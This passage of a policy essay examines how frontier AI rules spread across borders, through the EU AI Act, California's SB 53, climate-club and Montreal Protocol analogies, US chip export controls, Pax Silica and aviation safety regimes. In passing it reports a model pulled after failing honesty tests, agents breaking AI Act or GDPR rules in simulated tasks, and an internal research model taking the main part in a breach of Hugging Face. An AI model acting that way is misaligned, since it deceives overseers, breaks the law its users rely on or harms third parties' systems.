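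Market size clearly favours the EU in its dealings with American developers, because a few large companies dominate the industry and sell on both sides of the Atlantic. Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU rules to have less effect on China, because in 2022 its leading technology companies mostly stayed out of foreign markets or already had separate products for them. That may be changing, since some Chinese companies have answered the European Commission's recent requests for information.

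Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. By the end of 2021, European authorities had issued 990 fines and penalties under the GDPR, including one of €746 million against Amazon. Yet Siegmann and Anderljung also cite a report that 98 per cent of the major cases referred to Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. Enforcement of the AI Act has begun with similar gaps. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found that 20 of the training data summaries developers must publish were missing on the day the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

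The EU has strict rules for frontier models, but it is less certain that it will keep its AI rules strict. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Щось пішло не так* reports that the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, until December 2027. The duties on frontier models went ahead on schedule. The delay fits Bradford's prediction that the main limits on the EU's regulatory power would come from within the EU.

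The fourth condition holds for sales. European customers will not move abroad for access to a model, so a developer that wants to sell to them has to deal with the Commission. But a laboratory can relocate much more easily than its customers, and the AI Act does little to constrain a model that is still in development.

Some safety measures are harder to limit to one market than others. Training a second frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive, and a developer that secures one set of weights protects everyone from their theft. Tests of what the model can do are also useful everywhere. By contrast, a company can easily turn on a filter, a warning or a privacy setting in one region. European rules are therefore most likely to reach abroad when they cover the testing and security of models that American companies sell in Europe.

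### Signatures, delays and safety frameworks

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code of Practice, including Amazon, IBM and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which matters most for frontier risk. According to TechInformed, xAI accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", and Meta said that Europe was going "down the wrong path". No Chinese developer has signed.

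These signatures are weak evidence of a Brussels effect. The Act binds non-signatories too, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused to sign but has not left the EU market. It has released an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, which the Dutch company Nebius hosts, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

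Companies have also kept individual products out of Europe or released them late. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe in April 2025, and that its chatbots had reached the EU 18 months after the United States. The most systematic evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. For Meta alone, the figures were about 26 and 15 per cent.

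In such cases, the company responded to European rules by treating Europe differently, so people elsewhere got no extra protection. By contrast, OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Unlike a dispute over personal data, which may affect only one market, a fault in the model is a problem in every market.

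Developers mostly seem to use one safety framework worldwide. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. The model refuses advanced requests, such as writing working attacks on software flaws, and OpenAI plans to relax the limits for vetted security specialists (Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса*). The company thus distinguishes between users by who they are rather than where they live.

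However, the EU can't take credit for these frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023, before the AI Act became law. A binding EU duty might still stop companies from weakening their promises, but Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause even after signing the Code.

Compliance within Europe is also uneven. In a test of 12 frontier models, the Aithos Research Foundation gave AI agents simulated workplace tasks that could conflict with the AI Act or the GDPR. Digital Watch's *Aithos LARA reveals major AI compliance gaps* reports that the agents followed the law in 7 to 54 per cent of cases. The test measured the agents' conduct, not whether their developers had tested or secured them properly. Still, a company that sells the same model in every market may be selling one that falls short of European law.

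Few governments have copied the EU's frontier rules. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely to copy them than the US federal government, and that American states might adopt parts of them. China has kept its own system, and the US federal government has tried to restrain state laws. South Korea gives special treatment to "high-impact" uses of AI, much as the EU does to "high-risk" ones, but its computation threshold for the largest models is the same as California's. Even close similarity would not prove copying, because governments may independently reach similar answers to the same problem.

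### California's influence

Bradford's idea builds on the "California effect", in which companies that want to sell in California meet its strict standards and then apply them to all their production. California's market matters for AI too, but the state has power over frontier developers mainly because most of the American ones are based there. Its courts can easily reach their offices, staff and assets.

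California's SB 53 affects the rest of the world almost automatically. If a developer's framework requires a test before release, people in Brazil and Japan also benefit from the test and can read the published results. The effect is limited because developers write the frameworks themselves. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its broader safety policy voluntary, so its legal commitments in California need not include all of its voluntary ones.

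Other states, above all New York, have copied California more readily than they have copied Europe. California's computation threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and lawmakers did not take it from the EU. California's influence on other states could end quickly if Congress overrides state laws.

### Models that never reach the European market

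Suppose a developer outside Europe trains a dangerous model, uses it only for its own research and sells nothing in the EU. The AI Act's duties for frontier models would not apply, because the developer has not placed the model on the European market. Some of the Act's rules do cover foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, as Siegmann and Anderljung noted of the draft. If a European partner used the model's results, some of those rules might apply, but probably not the duties to test the model and secure its weights.

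California would still receive confidential risk summaries from a large developer based there. A developer with no connection to California, in a country with no frontier law, may have no specific safety duty. The US federal government reviews models before release, but the review is voluntary and is not a form of approval (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). A model that its developer never intends to release might not be reviewed.

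Ordinary criminal law still applies once someone suffers harm. If the model broke into a hospital's computers in Germany, German prosecutors could investigate, but they would need help from the developer's home country to seize company records or arrest anyone.

Standart reports that an internal OpenAI research model, never meant for public release, played the main part in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI sells other models in Europe, so it has a reason to answer the European Commission's questions, but a company that sells nothing there could ignore them.

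Open weights pose a different problem because Europeans can use a model even if its developer has no presence in the EU. The Commission treats a foreign company's posting of weights where Europeans can download them as placing the model on the market, even if the model is free, so the duties on systemic risk can apply. A company with European business has good reason to comply, but one with no offices, assets or sales in the EU may never pay a fine.

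A developer can also try to exclude Europe in its licence, as Meta did with Llama 4 by denying rights in the models to people and companies based in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a European company then builds such a model into a product and sells it, that company takes on the developer's duties. The Commission can then hold the company responsible, but a company that has only downloaded the weights cannot go back and make the training safer.

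Blocking a service does not remove open weights from circulation. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but people in Italy could still download its open models. An attacker can run a downloaded model at home whether or not its developer complied with the AI Act. For dangerous open weights, only a rule that applies before publication, in the place where the developer works, reliably helps.

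Meta has kept its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as the reasons the company generally doesn't open its best technology, according to TechCentral.ie. For now, Europeans therefore depend on a choice that Meta made for its own reasons and could reverse.

### What strict rules cost Europe

Critics object that European rules mainly deprive Europeans of products and investment. Euronews (2026) reports that technology companies increasingly blame EU law for late or cancelled launches, and GovAI's figures partly support them. GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases in the EU and Britain, and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power.

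The rules that caused the delays, however, were mostly about personal data, especially its use in training. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. Britain has similar data protection law but had fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the rules apply to AI. *AI at Risk in the EU* likewise blames how European authorities implement the GDPR rather than regulation itself. A government could therefore require careful safety testing without adopting the rules that caused most of these delays.

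The delays have also become less common. GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Over the whole eight years, the EU waited only once for the model that ranked highest on a leading index of capabilities. That model was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which reached Europeans as a web app 71 days late, although European software developers had access at the same time as American ones.

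GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access to AI models than regulation. American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the version of Mythos it had offered to selected organisations.

This evidence ends before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on frontier models. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers caution that enforcement could create new barriers. The study also relies on companies' public explanations, and a company may blame a regulator rather than admit that its product wasn't ready. The study can't count products that nobody built because the rules discouraged them.

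The effect on investment is harder to measure. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a Commission estimate that the draft AI Act would add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing high-risk systems, and another study's estimate of up to 17 per cent. These estimates do not cover frontier models, and the Commission described its own as a theoretical maximum. Europe attracts much less private investment in AI than the United States, but this was already true before the AI Act. Smaller companies are probably the most vulnerable, because they must spread the fixed costs of compliance over fewer sales.

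Delay can also bring benefits. Meta's Muse agent, which can shop and send emails for its users, reached Britain in November 2026, about two months after the United States. Britain's competition authority said its talks with Meta had led to fairer terms (The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*). Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, according to the data protection regulator (ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026). American users may have gained nothing from these changes, because Meta can write different terms for each country.

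## Making trade and chips conditional on joining

The EU can keep a model that breaks its rules out of the European market, but it doesn't penalise foreign governments that have no such rules. A club puts pressure on those governments because its members agree on a standard, then reserve some benefit for each other or penalise outsiders until they adopt it too. This pressure takes the place of an enforcer, although no member has authority over any other country.

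Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club: members share something like a public good, each gains even after counting its dues, they can exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves, and no member wants to leave. In trade agreements, the dues are keeping one's own tariffs low, and the benefit is access to other members' markets.

### How a penalty tips the balance

In the earlier example of ten countries, acting costs a country 2.5 and benefits each of the ten by 1. Without penalties, only three countries stay in a treaty. Now suppose each member also imposes a loss of 0.3 on every outsider, for instance with a tariff.

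| Other countries already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | −1.5 | 0 |
| **3** | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| **5** | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **6** | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| **9** | 7.5 | 6.3 |

A country that joins loses 1.5 overall, because it gives up 2.5 and gets 1 back from its own action. A country that stays out faces a penalty of 0.3 for each member. The two losses are equal when five other countries belong, and a country is better off joining when more than five do. A club of six therefore attracts a seventh country, which increases the penalty on the remaining three, and this continues until all ten have joined and no country is penalized.

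But a club of two or three countries would not grow, and its members would do better to leave. The founders need to start with six countries at once, which they can do through a treaty that takes effect only after six have ratified it.

Penalising non-members costs the members money. A tariff raises prices for shoppers in the country that imposes it, and an export ban reduces sales for that country's companies. These costs make joining less attractive, because a new member has to help penalise the countries still outside.

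| Effect on a member of penalising one outsider | Joining pays when |
|---|---|
| **Gains 0.1** | More than 3 others belong |
| **No effect** | More than 5 others belong |
| **Loses 0.1** | More than 6 others belong |
| **Loses 0.3** | More than 7 others belong |
| **Loses 0.9** | More than 8 others belong |

In every row, all ten countries would stay in a full club if they believed the threat of penalties. Suppose nine belong and the tenth refuses to join. Its cooperation would be worth 1 a year to each member, so if a year of penalties would secure a year of cooperation, a member should be willing to lose up to 1 by imposing them. If a member would lose more than that, the threat isn't credible. If the tenth country has clearly decided to stay out, even a small loss is a reason to drop the penalties.

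Enforcement is also a public good for the members, so each can free-ride on the others' penalties. The nine members together impose a loss of 2.7 on the outsider, though any loss above 1.5 would be enough to make it join. Three members could quietly drop their penalties without changing the result, but if a fourth did the same, the outsider would no longer have a reason to join.

### Two models of a climate club

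Nordhaus designed his club so that members would gain from penalising outsiders. A country joins by keeping its carbon price at or above an agreed target, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. Members charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. A large buyer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling to it.

He tested the design in a model of 15 regions with data for 2011, combining four carbon prices with 11 tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. Some of the results were:

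| Target carbon price | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| **Any** | 0% | 0 |
| **$25** | 1% | 9 |
| **$25** | 3% | 15 |
| **$50** | 2% | About 3 |
| **$50** | 6% | 13 |
| **$100** | 9% | About 4 |

In Nordhaus's simulations, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring every region into the coalition when the carbon price was $100. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, but the cost of the tariff to an outsider does not, so most regions would rather pay the tariff. When Nordhaus started with the Kyoto Protocol's original members and no penalties, the coalition collapsed in every simulation.

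One of his examples concerns the United States, with other rich countries already in the club and a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4 per cent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off. The difference is $15.6 billion in avoided losses plus $36.7 billion in gains from tariffs on the countries still outside. Those tariff gains disappear once every country has joined, so they help a club to grow but don't help to keep a complete club together.

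Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. He would have states amend trade law to permit the penalties and prohibit retaliation, but these amendments may be as difficult to negotiate as the climate treaty. He also warns of the danger to open trade, and offers the results as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal.

In their model, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, let outsiders retaliate. They also compare the club with carbon border taxes, which each government charges on imports according to their carbon content. The model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, using data for 2014.

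Border taxes reduced global emissions by only 1.3 per cent beyond what governments would achieve with carbon taxes set in their own interest. The best worldwide carbon tax would reduce them by a further 37.6 per cent, so border taxes achieved 3.4 per cent of the possible reduction. A club achieved 33 to 68 per cent of the possible reduction, depending on its founding countries.

The border taxes did so little for three reasons:

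- They depend on the average emissions of a foreign industry, so a single factory gains nothing by becoming cleaner.
- They miss goods and services that do not cross borders. Industries that trade little produce more than 80 per cent of the emissions from production.
- They reduce demand for fossil fuels, which makes fuel cheaper and encourages countries without a carbon tax to burn more.

A club instead puts the pressure on governments, which can avoid the penalty only by taxing carbon throughout their economies, including power stations and lorries that export nothing. With the EU and the United States as founders and a carbon price of $53, five countries joined in the first round, two in the second, and all had joined by the eighth. With China as a third founder, all countries accepted a price of $89, and the reduction in emissions rose from 18.6 to 28 per cent. The penalties were never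 used, because every country joined.

The EU's AI Act resembles a border tax, because it has little effect on models not sold in Europe. A club that penalised governments could also affect those models by putting pressure on their developers' home governments. Nordhaus's results suggest that a modest penalty might persuade a country to require a few weeks of testing, but probably wouldn't persuade it to give up its most advanced models.

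### How the Montreal Protocol used trade

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known success of this approach, though it also had other advantages. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to stop producing CFCs for most purposes by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010.

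The United States had good reason to act whatever other countries did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1987 that the CFC cuts would cost the country $21 billion. The agency put the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries acted too. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

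Parties to the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it. They later had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. An outsider could escape the ban by showing that it respected the same limits. The protocol took effect only after ratification by at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, so from the first day the founders had a large market they could close to outsiders. Closing it did them little harm, since their own manufacturers could make the sales that outsiders lost.

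China and India stayed out at first. They used few CFCs per person, but demand for refrigerators was growing fast, and they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990, the parties created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of giving up CFCs. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it.

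Substitutes were cheaper than many companies had feared. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had resisted controls, but in 1986 it supported international limits, and two years later it promised to stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements. Electronics manufacturers that had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent found they could use water-based cleaners or skip the cleaning. Some replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

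The most serious threat to compliance came in 1995, when Russia and several of its neighbours announced that they could not meet the 1996 deadline. The other parties offered help but attached conditions. They restricted Russia's exports of CFCs and tied financial aid to regular reports on its progress. Donors then paid to close the factories, and Russia stopped production at the end of 2000, about five years late.

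Every UN member has now joined the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls. Scientists who reviewed the evidence for the UN in 2022 expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. There has been some cheating. Smugglers supplied CFCs to American buyers in the 1990s, and in 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. The researchers detected the emissions by sampling the air, which would not reveal an unreported AI model.

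National interest probably explains most of what the first rich countries did, and the prospect of substitutes made it easier for their companies to agree. The fund best explains why China and India joined, since both had held out for money and joined soon after getting it. The trade ban mattered most to smaller exporters such as South Korea, which was building up its own CFC industry and joined in 1992.

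It is uncertain how much the ozone treaty's trade ban contributed to its success, because a threat that works rarely has to be carried out, which leaves little evidence to measure. Nordhaus cites Barrett's finding that very few treaties for global public goods get countries to do much more than they would alone, and that the few that do include external penalties. This supports using penalties, but the successful treaties may also have had easier problems to solve. Frontier AI lacks one of the main advantages of the ozone case, because nobody can yet sell developers an equally capable and reliably safe substitute at a similar price.

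### What an AI club could withhold

Members of an AI club would have several things to withhold, and most of them are already in the hands of a few countries.

| Benefit | Who controls it | When an outsider feels the loss | Cost to club members |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced chips** | American designers and Taiwanese factories | As it needs new chips | Lost sales and stronger foreign rivals |
| **Chip-making machines** | Mainly Dutch, Japanese and American companies | Over several years | Lost sales and servicing work |
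| **Cloud access** | Mainly American companies | At once | Lost customers |
| **Frontier models** | Mainly American and Chinese developers | At once | Customers switch to rival models |
| **Markets** | The EU, the United States and other large economies | Within months | Fewer products and higher prices |

Chips are the most obvious thing to withhold because outsiders cannot easily make their own. But a company keeps the chips it already has, so an export ban takes time to have an effect. If a company instead rents computing power from a cloud provider's data centre, the provider can end its access immediately.

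Withholding chip-making machines would require the support of the countries that would bear most of the cost. The US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would further restrict sales and servicing of the Dutch company ASML's machines for Chinese customers. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose it, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). ASML would lose Chinese business, while much of the strategic benefit would go to the United States. The lower rows of the second table show this situation, in which a penalty is expensive for those who impose it.

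Withholding model access is the newest kind of penalty. The export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. The Commerce Department was concerned that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The brief restriction did not distinguish between countries with strict AI rules and those with none, so no government could have restored its citizens' access by adopting a safety standard.

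### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its policy changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026:

- **January 2025:** The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups and limited how many chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply.
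- **April 2025:** The government required licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, which stopped the sales. In August it agreed to allow them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.
- **December 2025:** President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government.
- **November 2026:** The Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres.

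The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes the November rule. A seller needs a licence if a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit covers far more than frontier training, because 750 such chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations on the assumptions used earlier.

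The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. If a country tolerates evasion, the department may respond with measures such as import restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

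This is close to how a club works, because the United States threatens governments as well as companies. But it requires them to keep chips away from China. They do not have to test models, report incidents or secure model weights.

The abandoned Diffusion Rule came closest to a safety standard. It would have set security requirements for companies that wanted to build large data centres in the middle group of countries, and restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Both conditions would have made theft harder, but the rule did not require anyone to test how a model behaves.

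Smuggling weakens any penalty that withholds chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

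A larger case concerns Megaspeed, a company founded in Singapore that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. According to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026), a senator has asked why the Commerce Department failed to act on a classified warning about the company in May.

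Renting chips abroad was often legal before November, so some Chinese companies did not need to smuggle them. A developer in a country outside a safety club could likewise buy chips through a front company, or rent them in a member state if members did not check who was using their data centres.

The frequent reversals are also a problem. If the US sells access to chips for a share of the revenue or offers it in trade talks, foreign governments have reason to think they can get chips without changing their safety rules. The November rule appeared three days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) notes that Trump often makes such threats before their meetings.

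### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of everything needed to build AI, looks more like an organised club. It began in December 2025 with a handful of countries. By the following summer, it had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

Members have plenty to offer each other. In the founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they promise to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres and frontier models. It calls trustworthy systems essential to security but does not explain how to test whether a system is trustworthy.

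On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

In the full text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories declare that they share the task of protecting sensitive technology that hostile actors could steal or misuse, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. They also plan working groups, and the five proposed topics include "SI security and resilience". According to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*, SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's name for AI since President Trump renamed it by executive order.

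Neither declaration requires members to test frontier models, report dangerous failures or stop a risky project. Better protection against theft could still improve safety, and the working group on security could take up testing. But the organisers have shown little interest in restricting AI. In June, when 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, the US official in charge, Jacob Helberg, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National.

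According to a Hudson Institute transcript, Helberg has also presented Pax Silica as part of winning the AI race, with American systems as the global default. This is a reasonable aim for an American official, but it conflicts with the purpose of a safety club, which is to get every country, including rivals, to meet its standard.

Bean mentions criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in its membership, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico. If members can ignore the commitments, they lose little by breaking them, and outsiders have little to gain by staying out to avoid them. To become a safety club, Pax Silica would need a definite standard, a way to check compliance and a benefit that members actually withdraw from those who fail to comply.

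### When the main outsider is China

China objects to groups of this kind. After the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The State Department had said in 2025 that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any one country.

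The complaint is partly fair, though China has an interest in making it because it wants to buy the chips. A country can avoid a club's penalty by meeting the standard, but China cannot get unrestricted access to American chips by adopting better safety rules. The United States already withholds its best chips for military and commercial reasons, so threatening to withhold them over safety adds little pressure. The United States would have to offer to lift some of the restrictions, which could strengthen its main rival.

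The ten-country game also shows that a penalty can be too small to bring in a country with more to lose. Suppose the tenth country loses 5 rather than 2.5 by acting, because it would be giving up more in a race. If the other nine belong to the club, the tenth gets 5 by joining and 6.3 by staying out, even after the penalty. Each member would have to raise its penalty from 0.3 to more than 0.44 to bring it in.

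A large outsider can also retaliate. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chip-making equipment. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them, then suspended the controls in November under a trade truce in which the United States also suspended some measures. If the tenth country in the game can impose a loss of 0.4 on each member that penalises it, every member would be better off dropping the penalty.

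Withholding chips may also weaken the threat over time. Chinese companies that cannot rely on American suppliers have a stronger reason to buy from Chinese ones, and the Chinese government has discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips. As China's own chip industry becomes more successful, China has less to lose by staying out.

A safety club without China could still influence other countries. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates want large data centres and depend on American chips, so they would probably accept strict conditions. The United States could add requirements to the licences it already issues, such as requiring data centres to secure model weights and report very large training runs. This would make it harder for developers to move dangerous work to countries with weak rules. However, it would not directly restrain developers in the United States or China, and the American government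 would be asking others to accept duties that federal law does not impose on American companies.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's climate results support including China from the start, because its membership adds market power. The case is stronger for AI, since China is also one of the main places where dangerous models might be built. If the United States and China agreed on a standard, they could require every other country to meet it in order to get chips, minerals and market access. They could not easily penalise each other without provoking retaliation, so the agreement between them would still have to be self-enforcing.

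The United States and China are still far from founding a club that makes trade and chips conditional on joining. Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss warnings about AI safety problems and ways to share testing methods, VOA reported. Those talks are separate from Pax Silica, whose declarations do not mention any conditions on which China could join.

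## How states enforce standards on one another in aviation, shipping and finance

The United States and China would have precedents for making access to their markets conditional on AI safety standards. In aviation, shipping and finance, states already turn away foreign planes, ships and banks that fall short of international standards, although the bodies that write those standards cannot punish anyone. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Whether it would succeed depends on why the older arrangements work and where they have failed.

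| | Who writes the standards | Who checks | What a failing state or firm can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation** | ICAO, a UN agency | ICAO, plus American and European regulators | New routes to the United States, or all flights to the EU |
| **Shipping** | IMO, a UN agency | Inspectors in foreign ports | Days in detention, or access to ports |
| **Banking** | Basel Committee of central banks and regulators | Supervisors from other countries | Reputation, and sometimes permission to open foreign branches |
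| **Money laundering** | Financial Action Task Force | Officials from other countries | Foreign investment and banking services |

### Airlines

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states and sets minimum standards for matters such as pilots' licences and the airworthiness of planes. It audits how well each state supervises its aviation industry and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane.

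The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep foreign airlines from expanding in the American market. It began assessing other countries in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the agency assesses whether a country can oversee its airlines, rather than assessing each airline. Countries that meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) are in Category 1, and the rest are in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones.

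Costa Rica had held the FAA's Category 1 rating since 1996, and the FAA reassessed the country in October 2018 (Flight Safety Foundation). The FAA downgraded it in May 2019 and restored its rating in 2021, after further assessments and a meeting with Costa Rican officials (Air Freight News).

This penalty does little harm to the United States, because its own airlines can carry some of the passengers. While Mexico was in Category 2, from 2021 to 2023, American airlines could add flights between the two countries but Mexican airlines could not. In the game with ten countries, this is the case where a member gains by penalising an outsider. That gain gives the FAA a motive to be unfair, but the FAA has to justify its ratings by standards that 193 states have agreed on.

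According to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022), the rating applies only to flights to and from the United States and to foreign flights that American airlines sell under their own codes. A failing rating therefore has almost no effect on a country whose airlines don't plan to fly to the United States.

The EU bans airlines on its Air Safety List from its airspace. After its June 2026 update, the list covered 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries whose authorities supervised them inadequately, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Only 8 per cent of Europeans say they would still book a flight on a listed airline, so a banned airline can also lose passengers on routes outside Europe.

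The same update took every Kyrgyz airline off the list, which had included Kyrgyzstan since the EU first published it in 2006. To help end the ban, the Kyrgyz authorities had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven (ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026)). After an ICAO audit in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States had also trained Kyrgyz officials on site. Even with this pressure and help, Kyrgyzstan took 20 years to get off the list.

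Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and navigation also made flying safer, so these figures cannot show how much of the improvement was due to ICAO.

### The 737 MAX

Checking a new airliner takes years, so regulators rely heavily on the work of the country that builds it. This is a form of mutual recognition, where one jurisdiction accepts another's tests or certificates as equal to its own. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and the EU's aviation agency approved it later that month.

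The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that pushed its nose down if it seemed to be climbing too steeply, and a faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger it. During development, Boeing gave the software more power over the plane and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the low-speed change, so U.S. airlines' manuals did not mention the software. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares AI governance with aviation and other industries, warns of similar risks for AI if the same actors play several roles.

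In October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, the EU a day later, and the United States a day after that.

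Foreign regulators then stopped relying on the FAA's judgment. The EU's agency carried out its own review and let the plane fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

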